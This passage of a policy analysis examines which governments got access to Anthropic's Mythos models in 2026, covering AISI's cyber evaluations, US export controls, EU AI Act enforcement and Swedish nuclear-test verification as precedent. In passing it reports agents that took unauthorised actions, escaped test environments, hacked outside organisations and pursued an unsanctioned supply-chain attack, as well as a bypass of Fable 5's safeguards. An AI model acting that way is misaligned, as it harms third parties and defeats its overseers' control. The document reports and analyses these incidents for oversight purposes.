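AISI first tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges at several levels of difficulty. The model solved an average of 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks over five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). No model could complete any of these expert-level tasks before April 2025.

Those challenges test single skills, so AISI also ran its longer simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step corporate attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Across all ten, it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about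 18, only slightly more than the older model's average.

AISI had given the model access to the network, the simulation had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so the failure was weak evidence about industrial attacks. AISI expected better scores with a larger token budget, since performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

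Some accounts left out these limits. According to CEPA's article, AISI warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", a claim that goes well beyond the April findings.

AISI published its findings on 13 April. Two days later, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the cybersecurity risks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had acted on the findings.

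A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this version finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the corporate attack could easily be chance, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before.

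Repeated access also lets AISI measure the pace of change, which a government that receives one model once cannot do. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

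### What authorities in the EU could see

In April, POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said the conversations had given the agency insight into how the model worked, but the BSI had not been able to test it. The Dutch agency told POLITICO that the real impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details", according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*. Gizmodo's article took POLITICO's report to imply that some agencies had seen a limited preview, so it is not entirely certain that the other six had no access.

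The EU agency ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office was in continuing talks with Anthropic because the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the Commission did not answer when POLITICO asked whether those talks covered Mythos or whether the office had access to the model. *EU and Swiss Authorities Assess Cybersecurity Risks of Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that Swiss authorities were also assessing the model's risks while access stayed restricted.

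Contact increased over the following weeks. Anthropic briefed EU regulators in late April, and by 11 May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company about the model. However, EU officials could not check what Anthropic told them.

Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the European Parliament on 6 May that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities, and that other models would soon have them too. Since her office had no access to the model, the analysis must have relied on results from Anthropic, AISI and other testers. This was a small-scale scientific assessment that gave legislators a sound general warning, but it could not give the Dutch agency the technical details it lacked.

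### Washington, Brussels and OpenAI's offer

In mid-April, the White House and Anthropic were also still negotiating wider use of the model in federal agencies, even as officials tried to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions.

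At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies, as The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports about 70 additional companies. The two figures agree if the 120 includes the roughly 50 organisations that already had the model. Officials cited security, but they also feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve new users without limiting the government's use.

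The shortage of computing power is a poor reason to keep testers out. Ten runs of AISI's corporate simulation use at most a billion tokens, which would cost no more than about $125,000 at the prices Anthropic set for its partners. Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free credits for those partners.

The European Parliament's internal market committee held its hearing on 6 May without Anthropic, which said the invitation had come at short notice. Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called the company's absence "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

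LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the officials who did attend were calmer. Sioli confirmed that talks had not produced access, and said that Anthropic would come under her office's enforcement powers on 2 August. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, expected a few painful years but no "doomsday", since companies were already fixing flaws with less capable models. Despina Spanou of the Commission wanted attention to shift from one model to basic security, including an EU cybersecurity directive that some member states had not yet put into national law. Their view had merit, since AISI, after testing Mythos, advised organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep proper logs.

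Five days later OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own cybersecurity model. The offer came from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now handles the company's dealings with governments. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) named the AI Office as the recipient, but the Commission had not decided which body would get access and also mentioned ENISA and its digital department. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had already shared the model, but the Commission's statements describe an offer and continuing talks.

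It is less clear what the Commission had asked of Anthropic. Schaefer reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it had tried for weeks to gain access. But he avoided the question when a journalist asked him directly whether the Commission had requested access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 28 May officials still planned to request access at meetings in San Francisco, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. For part of the spring, Anthropic may therefore have not offered access rather than refused a formal request.

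MEPs mostly treated the affair as a problem of industrial dependence. In a debate on 19 May, the main political groups called for investment in European alternatives to models like Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). Developing these would take far longer than building a good testing institute, and would not give anyone a right to examine American models in the meantime.

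### Three contributors to the International AI Safety Report

POLITICO also asked for the views of Daniel Privitera, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, who had all worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Privitera said that Mythos was an early sign of how much access to frontier AI would matter, and that Europe had no plan for securing that access. Schaake was concerned that a private company controlled models with such far-reaching effects, and thought it was a good time to agree on disclosure rules and oversight. Bengio was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks, and wanted governments or third parties to be able to review the technology.

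A journalist looking for people to explain the problem found three contributors to the same report, a fair sign of their epistemic authority. But all three were commenting on a decision Anthropic had already made, and none described a way for Europe's role in the report to change it. Bengio's seat on the advisory board of AISI, the British testing institute, does connect him with a government that had access, but that connection did not come from anything the EU had contributed to the science.

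This is strong evidence against the substitution hypothesis, at least for access to models, because EU authorities were waiting for a briefing two months after the release of a report that EU-based researchers had helped lead. It is weaker evidence about the other signs of standing. The Commission did get its meetings, although its powers over companies that sell in the EU are a more likely reason than its scientists.

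### Why AISI had access

Anthropic has not explained publicly why it chose AISI. Comparing the UK with others that lacked access rules out some explanations.

| | Testing record | Member of Five Eyes | Subject to the AI Act | Part in the International AI Safety Report | Reported testing Mythos by end of May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Long | Yes | No | Commissioned it; nine Secretariat staff | Yes |
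| Canada | Not comparable | Yes | No | Chair's home country; five Secretariat staff | No |
| EU | Not comparable | No | Yes | Four of nine senior writers | No |
| Switzerland | Not comparable | No | No | One panel nominee | No |

(Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing network of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The last column depends on what governments and journalists have made public, so a confidential test would not appear in it.)

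Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, where binding obligations would apply. In a CEPA opinion article, *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, Ieva Ilves suggests that Anthropic may have kept the model in a closed preview partly to stay outside the Act, which carries fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

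The legal point helps explain why the EU could not demand access, but not why the UK got it, since the UK had no power to demand it either. Canada and Switzerland are also outside the Act, and neither had reported access. Even a normal release would not have helped the AI Office much that spring, because its enforcement powers were still months away.

Lawyers could also dispute whether the model fell outside the Act. EU guidelines treat a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service offered in the EU or affects people's rights there. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argued in Tech Policy Press that the rules apply from the start of training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. Nobody had tested either argument against Anthropic by the end of May.

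Technical skill fits the comparison better. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said AISI had a proven record. Technical skill includes keeping a dangerous model secure. When POLITICO asked the Commission how it would protect a model if it got one, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, which would not have reassured a developer worried about security.

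OpenAI offered its cyber model to the AI Office even though the office's ability to test models was unproven, so a developer can decide that the office is good enough. Skill does not guarantee access either, because Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, when AISI had more experience than ever.

Security ties with Washington are the hardest explanation to assess. The UK and the US agreed in 2024 to cooperate on testing advanced models, share methods and exchange staff. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI and so is not a neutral witness, calls the relationship "very robust" and traces it to Five Eyes. Membership of that network was clearly not enough by itself, because Canada is also a member and did not have the model. Canada also played a large part in running the safety report, which is evidence against the idea that Britain got access because of its own part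 in it.

American policy explains the EU's exclusion in May better than AISI's access in April. Anthropic maintained that it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, according to Quartz (2026). A source quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange whose news pages are weak evidence, said the White House was concerned about non-American governments in general, not the EU in particular. AISI, however, had finished its first tests by 13 April, while the White House and Anthropic were still repairing their relations. No public document shows whether Anthropic already needed clearance then. If it did, someone in Washington must have approved AISI's access, or the 2024 agreement may have covered it. If the requirement came later, AISI got access before it applied.

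Personal contacts probably helped, but nobody can isolate their effect. AISI's senior staff came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ. People who have worked at an AI lab know whom to contact there, but they also know how to test a model, so the same hiring gave AISI both contacts and skill. The AI Office also had contacts through the Code of Practice, and these led to meetings.

Each of these factors affected access only through the developer's decision. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same AI Office, the same EU law and the same US administration in the same month, and only OpenAI volunteered access. The models may not have been equally sensitive, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to look helpful while its rival was under attack. Even so, the contrast shows that neither the AI Act nor the AI Office's inexperience made access impossible. Anthropic changed course at the end of May, although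 the EU had not become noticeably better at testing in the three weeks since the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the company offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing.

The remaining possible explanations for AISI's access are its skill and Britain's ties with Washington. The spring's events cannot show how much each mattered, because the only foreign tester with access had both. That would require a comparison with an equally skilled tester in a country without those ties, and none existed in spring 2026.

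## How access to frontier models changed from June to October 2026

AISI had a long record of testing models, but this did not guarantee it access to Anthropic's newest ones after May 2026. In June the US government barred foreigners from using them and refused to exempt Britain. In September Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. During the same months, the EU gained a legal right to demand access to models. Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to a model in that period, though probably not because of that right.

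### Washington's order and its export controls

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to give the US government early access to the AI models most capable of hacking. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers that joined could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

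The tests could build on CAISI's existing evaluations, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out, but the order gave allied governments no role.

The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licences for releasing them. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export control powers to require a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the requirement as coming in an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a specific company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

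Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The US government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the government cut off its allies over an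 ability they could get from other models.

Allies had little success in changing the decision. Downing Street asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission negotiated with the White House and warned publicly that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The UK did not get an exemption even though it had AISI, most of the International AI Safety Report's Secretariat and a 2024 agreement with the US to cooperate on testing.

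Access changed because of a decision in Washington, while European science and testing stayed the same. This counts against all three hypotheses about where standing comes from. The evidence is limited because the controls lasted less than three weeks and the Commerce Department aimed them at all foreigners rather than at testers in particular. But it shows that a government that controls exports can override whatever standing others have earned by testing or assessment.

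The US government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, after the company had worked with officials on the risks, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Fortune (2026). On 30 June it lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the US government to expand access to partners in the US and abroad, so European testers were still waiting for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

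In the same post, Anthropic promised to give the US government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. It made no similar promise to any other government. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but a developer that has just had to switch off its newest products has a strong reason to join a voluntary framework. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

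Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's "recurring flip-flopping" and noted that the ban had covered cyber defenders from partner countries. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that the restrictions led allies to discuss a future without assured access to the best models. One British response, a paper publicised by the University of Surrey, recommended that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have to cover export controls explicitly, since the 2024 agreement on testing evidently did not help.

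### The AI Office's powers and staff

The EU gained more leverage on 2 August, when the AI Office became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, and the Commission can impose fines and restrict a model's sale in the EU. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, and a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

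The AI Office can compel access to a model, which AISI cannot, but only when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Act does not require developers to submit each model for approval before release, so the AI Office will often get a model later than AISI, which tests models before release.

It also has fewer people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office, and that most of the 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).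 The two counts may refer to different dates or include different posts. By either count, the unit has fewer than half as many people as AISI has technical staff, and it has to enforce a law as well as test models.

The AI Office did fill one important gap by appointing a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists model testing and evaluation among his subjects.

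The office can also draw on the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts and is separate from the UN panel. Forty-seven of them are EU nationals, and all 27 member states are represented. The other 13 include Yoshua Bengio and Maksym Andriushchenko, who worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, chairs the panel. The European Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, a step critics had asked the UN panel to take for its own members.

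If the Scientific Panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a power that contributors to the International AI Safety Report do not have. The office can respond by evaluating the model, and the Act allows it to appoint panel members to do so. People who mainly assess evidence can thus prompt a demand for access and help to use it, which fits the idea that assessment and testing complement each other. But the panel needs some evidence before it can send an alert, and it may not have enough if the developer has released little information.

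The Commission had expected these alerts to help much sooner. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that it planned to rely on them between August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, and August 2026, when it could enforce them. But the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, ten months into that period (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). During the dispute over Mythos Preview in April and May, when an alert might have been most useful, the EU had the legal mechanism but had not yet appointed the people to operate it.

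### ENISA gets Mythos 5

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted the three months from June, when selected partners received the model. The headline was already slightly out of date, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier and ENISA did not have it.

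The terms of ENISA's access are only partly public. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency received. This makes it hard to tell what ENISA's "testing" involves. If its access follows Anthropic's original offer of a place in Project Glasswing, ENISA might be looking for flaws in European software rather than measuring the model's abilities as AISI did. ENISA had published no results by early December, so other governments had nothing from it to use or check.

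There were several reasons for the delay. Anthropic made its offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, and the EU then had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source told Agence Europe in June that the two sides still had to agree on terms. They planned to meet on 18 June, but the US export controls arrived six days before that, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported. (Some accounts list ENISA among the bodies that the controls cut off. In fact it had an offer but no working access.)

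The offer came two months before the AI Office's new powers took effect, so those powers did not produce it, though they may have encouraged Anthropic to complete the deal. In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos once the powers began, if it needed to, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Thirty members of the European Parliament had also called for ENISA to get the model. In September, however, Regnier credited only "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. The public evidence fits a negotiated favour better than the use of a legal right, especially since ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on these models.

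OpenAI gave ENISA access faster. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and an existing arrangement with OpenAI probably helped. AISI had tested Astra before its release.

### AISI and Mythos 5.1

The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before the model's launch on 1 September. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release. Comparable American organisations did have access, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the account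 to unnamed people familiar with the matter, but neither Anthropic nor the British government publicly denied it.

Anthropic did not explain the decision and had not answered a request for comment when the trade publication ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. The spokesperson did not say whether AISI had asked for Mythos 5.1 or what the government would do about the lack of access.

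By mid-September, the three main European bodies had very different access to the newest models:

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Tested | Not before release | Tested before release |
| ENISA (EU) | Testing from September | No access | Access within about a week of release |
| AI Office (EU) | No access reported | No access reported | No access reported |

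Lack of skill cannot explain AISI's exclusion. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If CAISI was among the American organisations that received the model, Anthropic gave it to a less capable tester than the one it excluded.

Nationality is a better explanation, though incomplete. Neither AISI nor ENISA had Mythos 5.1, which would fit Anthropic keeping the newest version for Americans. Anthropic was also working closely with Washington on foreign access after the June controls. But no public document shows that American officials asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, and OpenAI shared Astra with AISI under the same administration. Anthropic may have seen little need for another full evaluation of an updated model, or been short of time.

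AISI's criticism is also a possible explanation, but a weak one. Its testers had caught agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI taking unauthorised actions in August, and OpenAI kept sharing its models after the same criticism.

Commentators disagreed about what the exclusion meant for Britain. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start", because Washington increasingly treats the American lead in AI as a security asset and might see foreign testers as trying to govern American technology from abroad. He argued that no serious British AI strategy would rely on AISI beyond the next two years. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it depends on developers to volunteer their models, and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The House of Commons science committee has asked the government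 whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient or whether it is considering new legal requirements.

One withheld model is not enough evidence for McBride's prediction. The AI Security Institute (AISI) still had access to Mythos 5, and on 23 October it published a study of why that model had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain during AISI's own testing. AISI did this work after the exclusion, and such work makes a tester useful to other governments. But Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 in June. Without pre-release access, AISI loses the chance to find such behaviour before a developer's customers do.

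Newton-Rex has the better case on the institutional problem, but compulsory testing would not solve all of it. Even if Parliament gave AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain, an American developer could keep a model off the British market or cite a US export control that barred it from complying. AISI could then have a claim against the developer, but British law would give it none against the US government.

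### Information requests after the summer's incidents

The AI Office first used its powers to ask for information. In October Virkkunen announced that it had sent requests to providers of the world's most advanced models. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models, but did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

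Constantin (2026) summarises the two cases in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. One was the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, including whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. These formal requests were a practical improvement on the voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire.

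Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel about the requests at a special meeting on 9 October, which the Commission had called to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor models effectively and whether AI could speed up its own development. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, does not mention any qualified alert, so the office apparently decided to make the requests itself.

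Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. If the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, a developer could cause serious damage before release without breaking the EU's AI rules, although laws against hacking would still apply.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that accidentally escapes a simulated environment and enters another company's systems fits that definition poorly, even though it might seem to be a real-world test.

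The Commission has a stronger argument in another part of the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. On this reading, a company that sells advanced models in the EU cannot ignore dangers that arise while it tests them. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model that was already on the market at the time of the incident. The office may be able to get most of its answers without settling whether the exemption applies, because it can ask how a company secures and monitors the models it already sells. The exemption would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine either company for the incidents themselves.

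A few dozen staff can read documents and ask follow-up questions, but checking whether a developer's containment works, or whether its model has the abilities the developer reports, takes experienced testers, computing power and somewhere secure to run the model. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are building a secure testing platform, which they plan to finish by the end of 2026. As of early December, there was no public sign that the AI Office had used its power to demand access to a model.

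## Earlier cases: nuclear tests, acid rain and climate

Sweden had no nuclear weapons, but for twenty years Swedish scientists chaired the group that designed the seismic part of the system for verifying the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. This is the clearest earlier example of a small European state gaining diplomatic standing through science, and Sweden could offer its own measurements as well as experts. In the acid rain talks of the early 1990s, governments also relied on agreed science based on shared measurements. The climate talks give reason not to credit the scientists too much, since Europeans helped lead the UN climate panel before both the EU's failure at Copenhagen in 2009 and its success in Paris in 2015.

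### Sweden's observatory at Hagfors

Governments that ban nuclear tests need a way to catch cheats. For underground tests they rely mainly on seismology, because explosions, like earthquakes, send waves through the ground that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. The hard part is telling a small explosion from a small earthquake. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the UK banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because nobody could yet verify such a ban satisfactorily, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic research institute by three of its scientists, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna.

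Sweden opened its own observatory in 1969 on seismically quiet granite bedrock near the town of Hagfors. It was meant to record nuclear tests for research and to share the data with other countries, as Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic explain in *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*. The defence research agency that ran it had reported in 1948 that Sweden had good prospects of building its own nuclear bomb.

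Hagfors let Sweden announce facts about other countries' nuclear programmes without asking them. In July 1985 Swedish military scientists reported a Soviet underground explosion near the White Sea the day after it happened, and suggested it was meant to divert a river, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Reports Soviet A-Blast Near White Sea* (1985). Sweden also published annual totals, and its count for 1986 was 12 American tests, eight French and one British, according to The Press' *Twenty-one nuclear tests in 1986* (1987).

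Stockholm was also a centre for assessment. In SIPRI's *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969), seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, reviewed what was known about detecting underground nuclear tests. They judged that explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, while those below one kiloton were difficult to detect. They also judged that 50 to 100 good seismic stations could monitor the world. At the UN, many delegations praised a summary of the report.

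The praise did not lead to a ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's disarmament minister when Hagfors opened, called the agreement a "disgraceful conspiracy between the two superpowers", according to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

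### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments had been sending seismologists to occasional meetings in Geneva since 1958. After one in July 1973, two young researchers from the Swedish defence agency, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that the meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate, Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story*. Sweden proposed one in the spring of 1976, and the negotiating body now called the Conference on Disarmament created it that July. The Swedish government hoped for at least partial progress while the superpowers disagreed about whether anyone could verify a test ban, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019).

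The Group's task was to specify how an international monitoring system would work. Taking part did not commit any government to negotiate a treaty, which made it easier for rivals to send experts. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, also credits its unusually stable leadership. International bodies normally rotate their chairs, but this one had only two in 20 years: Ulf Ericsson until his death in 1982, and then Dahlman himself. Both were Swedish. (Sweden joined the EU only in 1995, so for most of this period it was a European country outside the EU.)

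By 1978 the Group had a basic design in which more than 50 stations around the world would record vibrations and send a short description of each signal to international data centres. The centres would work out where an event had happened from the times at which different stations detected it. If an event looked suspicious, a government could ask for the full recordings, which contained far more data than the telex lines of the 1970s could carry routinely.

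The experts then tested the design in three large trials. Natural earthquakes gave them plenty of events to detect and locate, so they did not need a nuclear explosion.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 75 stations in 37 countries | 60 stations in 34 countries | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries took part |
| Data | Basic readings | Readings and segments of full recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request |
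| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | The same three and Canberra | Arlington only |
| Main result | Equipment and standards needed more work | One data centre would be better than several | A working prototype for the treaty's system |

Each trial exposed problems that a paper review would probably have missed. In 1991, for example, four centres analysed the data and took turns merging their lists of events. The Group concluded from this experience that the final system should have a single centre.

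Formal treaty talks began in 1994. Their mandate, quoted by the Acronym Institute, required negotiators to take the Group's work into account. The negotiators based the treaty's list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on those in the third trial and adopted, with slight changes, the Group's proposal for an auxiliary network. The prototype centre later passed its software to the treaty organisation in Vienna. The resulting system detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

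The negotiators also considered satellite monitoring but left it out, partly because of the cost. Ringdal and colleagues note that few countries knew the technology well and that nobody had run broad international tests of it. The seismologists had an advantage because they could offer a system that many governments had already helped to run.

### What Sweden and Norway gained

Sweden's role in nuclear test verification continued after the treaty. Dahlman led the treaty organisation's working group on verification from 1996 to 2006, according to the Asan Institute, and Hagfors became one of the treaty's auxiliary stations. CTBTO's *Executive Secretary meets Swedish Foreign Minister* called Sweden a "disarmament superpower", though this was a visiting official complimenting his host. The design of the monitoring system is much stronger evidence of Sweden's influence. Sweden proposed the group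 that designed it and led that group throughout, and the design became part of the treaty text that the UN General Assembly adopted by 158 votes to three.

This standing had limits. In October 1977, little more than a year after the Group first met, the United States, the Soviet Union and the UK opened talks on a full test ban without Sweden. Those talks failed in 1980 because of politics in Washington, London and Moscow. The Group's own work sped up only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and Soviet experts became more willing to exchange full recordings. Sweden also presented a complete draft treaty to the conference in *Letter dated 3 June 1993 from the Head of the Swedish Delegation* (Norberg, 1993). The draft shows what Sweden wanted, but the final text came from the Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, after two years of bargaining.

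Norway's experience suggests that the ability to measure tests gave a country influence. Norway was only an observer at the Conference on Disarmament, but Frode Ringdal of its seismic institute, NORSAR, was the Group's scientific secretary for all 20 years. NORSAR had some of the world's best instruments, in a place where the geology was ideal for recording Soviet tests.

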